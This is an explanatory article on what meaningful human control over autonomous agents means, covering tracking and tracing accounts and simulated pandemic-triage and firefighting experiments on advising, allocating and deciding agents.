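# What leads people to judge that humans keep meaningful control over autonomous agents' moral decisions

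## What meaningful human control means and how it can be measured

Meaningful human control is control that keeps an artificial agent responsive to human moral reasons and ensures that someone can fairly be held responsible for what the agent does. An artificial agent here is software or a machine that makes some of the decisions in a task by itself, such as a program that assigns hospital beds, a firefighting robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Regulators and designers ask for meaningful human control when such an agent helps decide whom to treat, rescue or expose to danger. This demand is easy to agree with but hard to make precise. Philosophers have tried to define meaningful human control, and experimenters have studied when people who work with agents believe they have it.

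### From weapons to hospitals

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms control. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the British organisation Article 36 with coining it. The weapons at issue select a target from sensor data and attack it without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

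In March 2013 a British minister assured parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that assurance with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would take only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Article 36 replied that a promise of "human control" excludes very little, because a person always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It called for three requirements to be met in each individual attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why the system suggests a particular object as a target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must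 be accountable for the outcome. A later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015), said that control must involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

UNIDIR observed that some people take control to mean an operator who monitors the system and makes every critical decision, while others think sound design and predictable behaviour are enough. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) looked at how people use weapons today and combined the two views. It called for operators to make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, but also for the weapon to be tested and the operators trained. On this view, human control depends partly on what is done before the operator uses the weapon.

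Governments have not settled what meaningful human control means. The review conference of the treaty on conventional weapons ended in November 2026 with a decision to keep working for two more years. A News reported that this fell short of the binding negotiations that the UN and many countries had called for. The phrase has also spread to medicine and road traffic, where the stakes for people's lives and safety can be just as high.

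The call for meaningful human control reflects a worry about what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where an agent causes harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) objects to closing the gap by having legislators simply name someone as responsible. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming a person who lacked these may be unfair, and courts may find the blame hard to enforce. Veluwenkamp (2022) cites several philosophers who deny that such gaps exist, and adds that control would matter even if they were right, because one would still want the correct person to have it.

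### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account that engineers could design for. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary human responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot make himself do it, fails the first requirement. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second requirement, because the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive from this two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

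The condition they call **tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts in its environment. The system must be one that would have behaved differently, in the appropriate way, if the facts or reasons had been different, so getting the right result once is not enough. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but was reacting to the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

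**Tracing** requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one of the people who design or use it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects.

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) built dilemmas of this kind into a simulated pandemic. If the hospital's guideline gives the bed to the more severely ill patient, the agent should assign it to her, but tracking also requires that it would have chosen the other patient if he had been sicker. An agent that had learned from past admissions might instead favour whoever arrives by ambulance, since ambulances mostly bring very sick people. Its choices would usually match the guideline,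 but it could pass over a dying patient who walked in. Tracking also covers changes in the reasons themselves, so if the hospital gave more weight to a patient's chance of survival, the agent's assignments would have to change too.

Tracing can fail on the same ward even if every employee is competent and well-meaning. A developer might know that the agent often underrates the illness of older patients, and assume that the doctor on duty will correct for it. The doctor might know that the family will come to her for an explanation, but have little training with the agent and think it better than it is. Then no single person both understands the agent and knows that she will have to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, with programmers and commanders, and say that it leaves a responsibility gap. They insist that tracing should ensure that somebody is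 able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as help find a culprit afterwards.

Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. On this account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and still uses it for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable because of that control. The two conditions also do not specify which moral reasons are relevant or how reliably a system must respond to them.

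The phrase "in a position to understand" is also vague. A doctor who could have opened an explanation with one click, but didn't, perhaps meets the condition if she had a quiet minute to read it. It is much less clear that she does if patients were getting worse in the meantime. Several of the experiments on human control involve situations of this kind.

### Whose reasons, and which kind

Veluwenkamp finds the tracking condition ambiguous because the reasons it refers to could be motivating or normative. A motivating reason is a state of mind, typically a belief together with a desire, that leads someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two differ when people are mistaken. For example, someone who wrongly believes it is going to rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one.

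On the ward, this difference could lead to a death. Suppose a laboratory has swapped two blood samples, so the doctor believes the woman is sicker when the man actually is. The doctor wants the sicker patient to get the bed. An agent that follows her intention gives it to the woman, while one that follows the relevant fact gives it to the man. Which agent tracks her reasons?

Veluwenkamp thinks that later work on the account has mostly shifted towards motivating reasons, or towards intentions and plans, and that this is a mistake. He argues from the theory of responsibility that gives tracking its appeal. A drug addict with irresistible cravings acts on motivating reasons all the time, but she cannot act on the good reasons to stop, so the theory counts her as lacking control. For tracking to draw any support from that theory, it therefore has to concern normative reasons.

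This creates a difficulty, because some defenders of the account also use tracking to identify who is responsible. They hold that the people whose reasons the system follows are the people in control. That works for motivating reasons, since a belief or a desire always belongs to somebody, but normative reasons may not belong to anybody in particular. For a classical utilitarian, the fact that one assignment of the bed would produce more happiness is equally a reason for the doctor, the developer and the hospital director. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. If all moral reasons are agent-neutral, knowing that the autonomous agent responded to them doesn't help identify who is in control.

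One reply is that some moral reasons are not agent-neutral, but this means rejecting several widely held moral theories. Another is to return to motivating reasons, but the whole account would then need a new justification. Veluwenkamp prefers a third reply, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking then concerns only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone determines who is responsible for what the system does.

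This looks like the right choice, and it requires little change to the original account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already allowed that the reasons a system tracks may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, and need not be the operator's. For experiments, though, the choice means that evidence that an agent assigned the beds well does not show who is responsible for the assignments.

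### Where the human stands

Engineers and diplomats often describe human involvement with the image of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody intervenes. Many countries have supervised weapons, such as the automatic modes of missile defences mentioned in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014). Scharre and Sayler (2016) describe a weapon with the human out of the loop, which selects its own targets over a wide area after a person launches it.

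Where the human is positioned is a poor guide to whether their control is meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but may lack the information or options to influence anything that matters. They also accept that careful planning could in principle keep a weapon under control with nobody present at the attack, because control does not require someone close by in space and time. However, they doubt that current commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough for this.

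Research on joint work between humans and agents uses a finer division, which van der Waa and colleagues set out for their hospital:

- The agent advises. It recommends a place for each patient, and the human makes every decision.
- The agent allocates. It assigns decisions that involve moral values to the human and keeps the rest for itself. The human can override this allocation and take a decision back.
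- The agent decides under supervision. It learns the human's priorities beforehand and then places all the patients itself while the human watches.

Only the advising agent fits the loop metaphor neatly, with the human in the loop. With an allocating agent, the human is in the loop for decisions about the last intensive-care bed and on the loop for routine cases. The word "supervision" can mislead, because the supervisor in the hospital simulation could ask the agent to explain its decisions but could not stop them. She influenced the agent by setting the priorities before the task and correcting them for the next one.

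### Three things that researchers measure

Tracking and tracing concern how a whole system would behave in many circumstances, most of which never arise during an experiment. Researchers therefore use narrower measures, which fall into three kinds that are easy to confuse.

*Felt control* is how much control a person says they had when asked in a questionnaire or interview. A *control score* is researchers' measure of how much meaningful control a person had, computed from several measures. The person may disagree with it. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed three components for measuring meaningful control, including felt control, and a later study of simulated firefighting computes a composite score. A *responsibility rating* is a judgement of how responsible someone is for an outcome. People may rate themselves, or observers may rate them, and the two ratings may differ.

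Each of these measures captures at most part of the philosophical account. A factual quiz about the agent's rules tests part of the understanding that tracing requires. Asking people whether they feel responsible touches on tracing's other requirement, that they be aware they will have to answer for what happens. Measuring tracking requires observing what the agent does when the patients or the guidelines change, which a questionnaire about feelings cannot show.

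Suppose a nurse confirms or rejects every recommendation from an advising agent, so she reports that she was fully in control. But she has never opened an explanation, cannot name the facts the agent weighs, and usually accepts its advice. A researcher whose measure of control depends on understanding will give her a low score. Then a patient dies, and the relatives, who know only that she made the final decision, hold her entirely responsible. Her colleague set the priorities of a fully autonomous agent himself and can predict nearly every assignment it makes, but he cannot stop it. He may say that he had no control at all, yet he would score high on a measure based on understanding and on the agent's agreement with his values.

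The example of the first nurse is plausible. The seven health professionals whom van der Waa and colleagues interviewed generally reported adequate control with the advising agent but hardly used its explanations. Such a small sample shows that this combination occurs but gives little indication of how common it is.

The wording of a questionnaire can also blur these differences. Van der Waa and colleagues found no validated questionnaire for control over a task shared with an agent, so they wrote eight statements of their own. One is about the difficulty of keeping an overview, and another is about time pressure. A third, "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients", measures responsibility, although the questionnaire is about control. They used the answers mainly to prompt questions in the interviews, and reported felt responsibility separately. Averaging all eight statements would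 have hidden whether control and responsibility rise and fall together.

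## Pandemic triage with an advising, an allocating and a deciding agent

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, twice asked people to run a simulated hospital during a pandemic with the help of an artificial agent. In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues watched seven health professionals do the task and interviewed them. In February 2021, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 21 people from outside medicine and tried to measure how much meaningful control they had. The professionals said they lost control when they could no longer overrule the agent. Among the lay participants, the number of patients who survived differed between agents, but participants' ratings of their own control did not differ reliably.

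### The simulated hospital

The participant plays the physician on duty in an emergency unit. In each round, 16 patients arrive in quick succession, and the participant must send each one to intensive care, the ordinary ward or home. A card shows each patient's symptom severity, fitness, age, profession and family situation. Participants can place the patients in any order, but patients who wait get sicker and may die first. The 2021 version had six ward beds and three intensive-care beds, too few intensive-care beds for all the severely ill patients.

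Participants worked with a simplified version of Dutch triage guidelines. In *Ethical Advice for an Intensive Care Triage Protocol in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Verweij, van de Vathorst and colleagues describe how Dutch medical organisations asked a group of ethicists to help draft such guidance when intensive-care beds were at risk of running out. One of the rules gave a health worker who had caught the virus on duty priority over a similar patient with another job. When the guidelines did not settle a case, participants had to rely on their own moral values.

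The professionals gave the simulation an average of about 76 out of 100 for its resemblance to real triage, and nearly the same mark for the realism of its stresses. Two of them thought the patients arrived too fast. The lay participants could not judge this from experience, but the scenario was topical. In February 2021, many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to ration care, and the media were debating whether a patient's age or profession should count.

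### How the agents placed patients

Participants worked in turn with an advising, an allocating and a deciding agent. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* had earlier proposed describing such divisions of work as reusable patterns. The agents were simpler than participants may have assumed.

To build the advising agent for the interviews, van der Waa and colleagues asked ten people without medical expertise where they would place each patient if there were enough beds. The agent recommended the most popular answer, or the next most popular one if those beds were full. It also showed the patient's chances of survival with each kind of care.

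The allocating and deciding agents used a points rule. A patient starts with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms or 1 for mild ones. Before working with these agents, the professional answered four questions about whether age, profession, gender and having children should affect a patient's priority. For each preference the professional stated, a patient who fits it gains 0.25 points and a patient who does not loses 0.25. Patients with at least 2.5 points go to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 go to the ward, and the others go home.

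Suppose a doctor gives priority to people under 60, to health workers and to parents, and has no preference about gender. A 45-year-old nurse with two children and average symptoms gets 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.75 points, so she goes to intensive care. A 70-year-old retired carpenter with no children and severe symptoms gets 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.25 points, so he goes to the ward. If the doctor had stated no preferences, the carpenter would have gone to intensive care and the nurse to the ward.

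The doctor chose the direction of each preference but not its weight. She might be dismayed to learn that three mild preferences can outweigh the difference between average and severe symptoms. The allocating agent would not have passed this decision to her, because it handed patients over only when two with the same score competed for one bed. It would have decided for both the nurse and the carpenter itself unless the doctor noticed them and took the decision back. The deciding agent gave a contested bed to whoever came first.

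### Felt control with and without an override

Each professional first worked alone and then with the advising, the allocating and the deciding agent, always in that order. They thought aloud while they worked and answered questionnaires after each round with an agent.

With the advising agent, participants found the task difficult and stressful, but most said they could cope with the time pressure, and the survival figures helped. They reported adequate control and thought all their placements were in line with the guidelines and their own values. Their accounts of how they used the advice make these reports less reassuring. They took the agent's agreement with their first opinion as confirmation, and many changed their minds when it disagreed. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the "other doctors" were the ten people without medical expertise.

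So a person can make every decision and feel in control while the advice determines many of the outcomes. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, Van der Stigchel (2021) tested this in another simulation of pandemic triage by giving participants either a biased or an unbiased advising agent, without explanations. Participants with the biased agent did not resist or correct for its bias in their decisions.

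The form of the advice may matter, though. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and lay people chose between sending medical help and sending the police to a mental health emergency. They showed no bias without advice, but when a biased algorithm recommended an action, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a feature of the case, they kept to their original, unbiased judgements. The TNO professionals valued the advising agent's survival statistics most, and five missed having these figures when they moved on to the allocating agent. An agent that supplied only the statistics might have left them with more actual control, as well as a stronger feeling of control.

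Opinions of the allocating agent were divided, but everyone liked being able to overrule its allocation and said that this added to their sense of control. Van der Waa and colleagues do not report how often anyone did so, so it is unclear whether people need to use an override to feel in control or only to have one. One professional deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner.

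However, five professionals agreed or strongly agreed that it was hard to keep an overview when sharing the work with the agent, because they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. Every bed the agent filled was one they could no longer use. Three said this often put them under too much pressure to exercise adequate control. Two others felt no such strain. They had noticed that the agent followed their stated values, so they left its patients alone and concentrated on their own.

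These numbers should be read loosely, since five and two add up to seven professionals, even though a technical fault kept one from working with the allocating agent at all. Van der Waa and colleagues also report the preferred agent inconsistently, writing in different places that three, five or all of the professionals favoured the advising agent.

The professionals agreed more about the deciding agent. All of them found it uncomfortable to work with and stressed that they could not overrule it. One did not feel part of a team because they had no role in the decisions. Two said that the agent kept to their stated values, and three said that they understood its reasoning, but neither made them feel in control. Four said that the pace and the loss of overview left them with no motivation to supervise it. Six ranked it last, and the seventh preferred it only if the human could overrule it.

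The fixed order makes these comparisons less reliable. The agents became more autonomous over a two-hour session, so tiredness may account for some of the professionals' reluctance to supervise. People who have just had an override may also miss it more than people who never had one. Still, tiredness does not explain why they kept naming the missing override as the problem. The interviews are good evidence that these seven people cared about being able to step in, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect is or how many others would share their concern.

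### How responsible the professionals felt

The professionals also rated how responsible they felt for the patients' well-being, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.58 with the advising agent and 4.16 with the allocating agent, which van der Waa and colleagues describe as a slight decrease. With the advising agent, four people answered 5 and three answered 4, a total of 32. One of these seven missed the allocating agent, and without that person the total is 27 or 28. The remaining six averaged 4.16 with the allocating agent, which corresponds to a total of 25, so their combined ratings fell by two or three points.

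That is too little to show that sharing decisions with an agent weakens responsibility. The interviews do suggest that it does, since the professionals said they felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's. They felt least responsible with the deciding agent, for which van der Waa and colleagues report no average. This would be a serious problem in a real hospital, because the person expected to answer for the agent's placements would see them as someone else's responsibility and have little reason to check them.

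### Explanations that few people read

All the professionals said that explanations were important or useful, yet they seldom read them during the task. The agents could explain how confident they were, which facts about a patient had counted for or against a placement, or why they preferred one placement to another. Most explanations were text, and patients got sicker while the professionals were reading. One said that reading a single explanation from the deciding agent meant missing three other patients. Several professionals suggested that pictures would be quicker.

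Trust was another reason professionals ignored the explanations. One ignored them because he took the advising agent to represent other doctors. Two let the allocating agent keep its patients without looking at its explanations, because checking would have taken too long. Designers add explanations partly to keep people from trusting an agent too much, but people who do are the least likely to open them.

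The favourable ratings deserve some caution. The professionals gave the advising agent's explanations, which they had mostly not used, a mildly positive average of 3.38 out of 5 for usefulness. They gave these ratings after the round, while looking at screenshots and with no patients waiting. For the deciding agent, van der Waa and colleagues report an average of 3.67 from the five people who read its explanations. Five whole-number answers cannot produce that average, so the figure probably includes someone else's rating.

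When the professionals asked for an explanation, it was usually because the agent had contradicted their own opinion. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that users of a medical decision tool also spent longer on a case when they disagreed with the tool. With explanations, they took a median of 38 seconds when they agreed and 84 seconds when they disagreed. Without explanations, the medians were 48 and 61 seconds. Explanations made agreement significantly faster, but the slowdown for disagreement was not statistically significant. If a similar pattern held in the simulated hospital, a doctor in a hurry would have had one more reason to go along with the agent.

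More time might not have made the explanations more effective. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 32 physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, then saw a computer's estimate and could revise their own. They had four hours, and half of them finished at least an hour early. The physicians believed that two different systems were advising them, one of which explained its estimates, but both gave the same figures. They typically moved 31 per cent of the way towards the advice with an explanation and 35 per cent without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

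Yet when Laxar and colleagues later asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave the system with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the one without a median of 4. The explanations contained some invented factors and random values, and physicians questioned parts of them, so better explanations might have had more effect. Even so, how much people trust a system doesn't always match how much they use its advice, which is another reason not to treat praise for explanations as evidence that they improve control.

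A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that a tool for assigning patients to beds might need less explanation than one for telling pneumonia from a similar illness. That seems right for routine moves within a hospital, but it is harder to accept for the last intensive-care bed, where an explanation might be the only way for a doctor to discover that the deciding factor was whether the patient had children.

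### Priorities that take effect later

Stating priorities before the round was also a form of control, and with the deciding agent it was the only one. None of the professionals experienced it as control, even though some saw that the agent followed their answers. Van der Waa and colleagues infer that felt control depends on how soon people can see the effects of what they do. When a doctor takes a decision back, the patient's placement changes at once, but an answer about age takes effect only when a patient it applies to arrives, and even then the doctor may not notice. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that agents could explain the consequences of such instructions in advance, for example by simulating their own behavior.

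The suggestion is sensible, but the interviews cannot show that delay was the cause. The professionals' influence on the deciding agent was delayed, but they also had no way to override it, and it always came last. They could not correct their priorities and watch the correction work, because the deciding agent reused the answers they had given for the allocating agent. They also had no say in how much each preference counted, so they may have been right to feel that they controlled little. Isolating the effect of delay requires varying only the delay, as some later laboratory studies of felt control do.

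### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues wanted measures that were practical to collect and would detect differences between agents. They divided meaningful human control into three components and did not combine them into a single score.

**Subjective control** means the same as felt control. Participants rated two statements about the difficulty of keeping an overview and about time pressure, and two about whether their decisions had led to a good distribution of care. They also looked again at four randomly chosen patients and said how content they were with the decisions.

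**Normative control** is the ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority. Van den Bosch and colleagues measured it as the proportion of placements that followed the guidelines. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience had judged which placements (intensive care, the ward or home) were acceptable for each of the 64 patients.

**Moral control** is the ability to make the team act on one's own moral values. Participants had stated whether age, gender, family situation and profession should affect a patient's priority, and in which direction. Each placement then scored +1, 0 or −1 depending on how well it fitted these values. For a participant who gives priority to married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scores +1, to the ward 0, and home −1. The participant's result is the average score over the round's 16 patients.

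In the interviews, the questions on control included a statement about feeling responsible for the patients. That statement was now part of a separate measure, moral load, which also covered reluctance to make certain choices, discomfort about them, and having to choose when the guidelines were inconclusive. Responsibility was therefore measured separately from felt control but together with discomfort, so a drop in moral load could mean that people felt less responsible, more at ease, or both.

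Participants first worked alone, then stated their values, and then worked with the three agents in random order. Since the interviews, the agents' points rule had changed to include fitness and to use the guidelines' priorities for age and profession where participants had no preference of their own. The allocating agent also passed more decisions to the human. It handed over patients whose scores were within half a point of each other, and it alerted the human when a shortage of beds forced it to choose a lower level of care. In their abstract, Van den Bosch and colleagues instead describe the human as assigning patients to the agent, which would be a more active role.

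### What differed between the agents

The table gives the results for all measures. "Alone" means the round without an agent, which the tests for liking and believability did not include.

| Measure | Overall test | Differences between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control, four statements | χ²(3, N = 19) = 6.17, not significant | None |
| Contentment with decisions | χ²(3, N = 21) = 3.74, not significant | None |
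| Following the guidelines | F(3, 60) = 18.79, p < 0.05 | Allocating above advising (t = 3.31), alone (5.58) and deciding (8.37); advising above alone (3.15) and deciding (2.76) |
| Fit with personal values | F(3, 18) = 2.49, p = 0.09 | None |
| Moral load | χ²(3, N = 19) = 9.44, p < 0.05 | Deciding below alone (Z = −2.48), advising (−2.86) and allocating (−2.91) |
| Number of survivors | F(3, 18) = 33.7, p < 0.01 | Advising above alone (t = 7.1) and deciding (8.60); allocating above alone (2.26) and deciding (4.94); advising and allocating also differ (2.81) |
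| Health of survivors | F(3, 18) = 3.24, p < 0.05 | Deciding differs from alone (t = 2.82) and allocating (2.14) |
| Liking the task | χ²(2, N = 21) = 10.3, significant | Deciding lowest |
| Believability of the task | χ²(2, N = 21) = 9.46, significant | Deciding below advising (Z = −2.3) and allocating (−2.4) |
| Difficulty of the task | Not significant | None |

Van den Bosch and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for liking and believability, but the chi-squares correspond to about 0.006 and 0.009, which are still significant. The moral load result is also fairly solid. After a strict correction for six comparisons, the deciding agent would no longer differ significantly from working alone, but it would still differ from the other two agents.

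Guideline adherence and patient survival were both higher with the advising and allocating agents than when participants worked alone or watched the deciding agent. Moral load dropped only with the deciding agent, which also made the task least likeable and believable. The difference between moral load and guideline adherence is clearest in the round without an agent, where participants felt as much moral load as with the advising or allocating agent but followed the guidelines least often.

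Participants' sense of control followed neither pattern. Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their abstract that participants "were able to exercise more control" with the advising and allocating agents. The evidence for this is how well the teams followed the guidelines, since participants did not report significantly more control. They also conclude that their measures of subjective control are sensitive to differences between agents, but the differences they cite are in believability, engagement and moral load. Their two measures of subjective control, the four statements and the contentment ratings, detected no differences between the agents.

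The lay participants did not necessarily disagree with the professionals. With 19 people, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, and its p-value was about 0.10. More importantly, none of the four statements was about whether the participant could have changed a decision, which was what the professionals cared about most. A participant who had watched the deciding agent without being able to stop it could still sincerely agree that the patients had ended up well distributed. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that some participants may have thought only of the decisions they made themselves. Many participants also told the experiment leader that the task was difficult and that they were aware of its dilemmas, which fits poorly with the ratings.

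The measure of moral control worked less well. On a scale from −1 to 1, average scores were −0.02 for working alone, 0.12 for the advising agent, −0.22 for the allocating agent and −0.14 for the deciding agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues found no relationship between people's stated values and the placements. They suspect that brief questions about age or profession do not make people reflect deeply enough, and recommend conversations about concrete situations instead. They also say participants may have had no real moral beliefs about these factors.

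The scoring itself looks like a larger problem. The participants' values were meant to help choose between patients with equal medical needs, but the score applies them to every patient. Sending home a married patient with mild symptoms is clearly right, yet it counts against a participant who favours married people. The deciding agent's rule included each participant's own stated values, so a good measure should have given it at least a small positive score. It scored slightly below zero, so the measure probably cannot detect moral control in people either.

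### Whether following guidelines shows control

The agents therefore differed on only one of the three components, normative control. Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that a team can follow the guidelines without anyone controlling it, and they call adherence to guidelines "a weak measure" that correlates imperfectly with control. But they argue that consistent adherence is still good evidence of control, especially if participants can explain their decisions.

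The results for people working alone count against this reply. These participants made every decision themselves and nobody could overrule them, but their adherence was the lowest. If adherence indicates control, they had less of it than people who had handed part of the work to an agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues could answer that control means achieving one's aims despite disturbances, and that someone overwhelmed by a stream of patients does not have much of it. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it differs from being able to step in, and it makes control hard to distinguish from performing well.

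The measure could also penalise good judgement. Only 54 per cent of placements followed the guidelines, partly because there were too few beds. The ambulance nurse had judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If a severely ill but fit patient arrived early, a participant might send him to the ward because she expected worse cases soon, and the score would count this as a violation. Van den Bosch and colleagues call this a smart strategy that can help the group as a whole, but add that their design cannot establish whether participants used it.

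The figures are also not a clean comparison of the agents. The random order prevented practice from favouring any one agent, but everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement with the advising and allocating agents may be due to practice. Each condition also had its own series of 16 patients, the same for every participant. Van den Bosch and colleagues made the four series similar, but if one contained easier cases, the random order would not correct for that.

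This matters most for the deciding agent. Nobody could intervene in its decisions, so its results reflect one points rule applied to one series of patients, with small variations for each participant's values. The rule had obvious weaknesses. It reserved intensive care for patients with at least 3 points, and severe symptoms were worth exactly 3. A severely ill 50-year-old with low fitness and no other relevant factors would get 2.9 points and go to the ward even if intensive care was empty. The poor results may therefore reflect this rule as much as the absence of human control. But the allocating agent used the same rule, and its team followed the guidelines most often. Human involvement may well have made the difference, but Van den Bosch and colleagues do not report results separately for the patients the agent placed and those the human placed.

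A more direct test of the tracking condition would change the guidelines between rounds, for example by giving more weight to fitness, and check whether the team's placements changed accordingly. Researchers could also compare teams whose human leader could pass on the change with teams whose leader could not, to see whether the human has any part in meeting the condition.

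## Firefighting with a less and a more autonomous agent

The agents in the hospital simulation differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected people's control. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) compared two firefighting agents that differed only in how many morally sensitive decisions they kept for themselves. All 72 participants worked with both agents and could overrule either one. Their control scores were slightly higher with the less autonomous agent. Participants took more decisions back when the agents listed the potential consequences of each option, but their control scores were not measurably higher.

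### The simulated fire

The simulation imitates how the Rotterdam fire brigade works with its firefighting robot. An agent called Brutus or Titus searches a burning building with 14 offices, while the participant follows it on a map and communicates with it through messages and buttons. The building will collapse after 150 simulated minutes, each lasting six seconds, so each task takes at most 15 minutes.

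Four kinds of decision come up:

- Every 20 game minutes, the team must either keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire.
- When the agent finds mildly injured victims in a burning office, it can put out the fire first or evacuate them first. Putting out the fire sometimes brings iron down from the roof, which blocks the exit. Evacuating first sometimes lets the fire spread.
- After 30 game minutes, the team must decide whether to send in human firefighters to find the source of the fire.
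- When the agent finds a critically injured victim, the team must decide whether to send in firefighters to rescue them.

The firefighters turn back if conditions are too dangerous, so a participant's mistake can waste their time but not get them killed.

Before each decision, the agent announces whether it will decide or leave the decision to the participant. The participant can accept this, take the decision from the agent, or hand back a decision the agent has left to them. Unlike the hospital's allocating agent, the firefighting agents hand over a decision when they predict that it is too morally sensitive for them.

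### How the agents predicted moral sensitivity

A decision is morally sensitive to the extent that it affects people's welfare, rights or values. To model moral sensitivity, Verhagen and colleagues first asked expert firefighters which facts mattered most for each of the four decisions. They then described two versions of each decision to 54 people, who rated its moral sensitivity from 0 (not sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive). Respondents also said which changes in the facts would have raised or lowered their ratings.

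This produced 1,153 data points. Eight ratings from each of 54 people make only 432, so most of the data presumably come from the answers about changed facts. Verhagen and colleagues used the data to fit a linear regression for each decision, and dropped the duration of the fire because it did not predict the ratings significantly. The agents start from a fixed value and adjust it for the facts they find:

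| Decision | Starting value | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching or fight the fire | 0.37 | +3.74 if the number of victims is unknown, +4.63 for one victim, +4.65 for several; +0.002 per minute until collapse; +0.39 if the fire's source is unknown |
| Extinguish or evacuate first | 2.20 | +0.31 per victim; −0.41 if smoke spreads at normal speed, −2.22 if it spreads slowly; +1.73 if the fire's source is unknown |
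| Send firefighters to find the source | 3.58 | +2.27 if the number of victims is unknown, +3.76 for one victim, +3.26 for several; −0.020 per minute until collapse; −0.61 if the temperature is above the safety threshold, −1.48 if it is below |
| Send firefighters to rescue a victim | 6.47 | −0.050 per minute until collapse; −1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold; −0.48 if the victim is close to the fire's source |

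Suppose the agent finds a critically injured woman 40 minutes before the building will collapse. The temperature is above the safety threshold, and she is far from the source of the fire. The predicted moral sensitivity of sending in firefighters is then

6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47.

The less autonomous agent hands over any decision with a predicted sensitivity above 3.5, so the participant decides whether firefighters should risk their lives for her. The more autonomous agent hands over only decisions above 5.0, so it makes this one itself. If the temperature were below the safety threshold, the predicted sensitivity would fall to 2.56 and neither agent would hand over the decision.

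The agents differ most late in the game. The temperature passes the safety threshold 50 minutes before the collapse. For a victim far from the fire's source, the less autonomous agent hands over the rescue decision from that moment, as long as the temperature stays high. The more autonomous agent keeps the decision until about 29 minutes remain, when three minutes of actual play are left.

The equations are a reasonable way to make two agents behave differently, but they are a rough guide to what matters morally. Both versions of the rescue decision in the survey gave 30 minutes until collapse, so nobody rated two descriptions with different amounts of time remaining. The weight of the remaining time must therefore be based on what people said about changed facts.

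The first equation also means that the more autonomous agent always decides for itself whether to keep searching if the number of victims is unknown, because the prediction for that decision cannot exceed 4.80. If there are several victims, the prediction is at least 5.02, so the agent always hands the decision over. This is odd, because calling off a search without knowing whether anyone is still inside seems at least as serious as calling it off with a known number of people left.

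This matters for the tracking condition because the firefighting agents respond to facts that experts selected, but the weights of those facts come from the average opinion of survey respondents. Unlike the hospital participants, who stated some priorities, the firefighting participants had no say in how the agents predicted moral sensitivity, but they could overrule every allocation based on those predictions.

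### The reference value of 4.2

The survey respondents also rated how comfortable they would be if the robot made each decision, from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). Their comfort fell as moral sensitivity rose, and a regression line crossed from positive to negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues treated this as the appropriate threshold for handing decisions to a human. They chose 3.5 and 5.0 for the two agents because these are simple numbers roughly equally far from 4.2.

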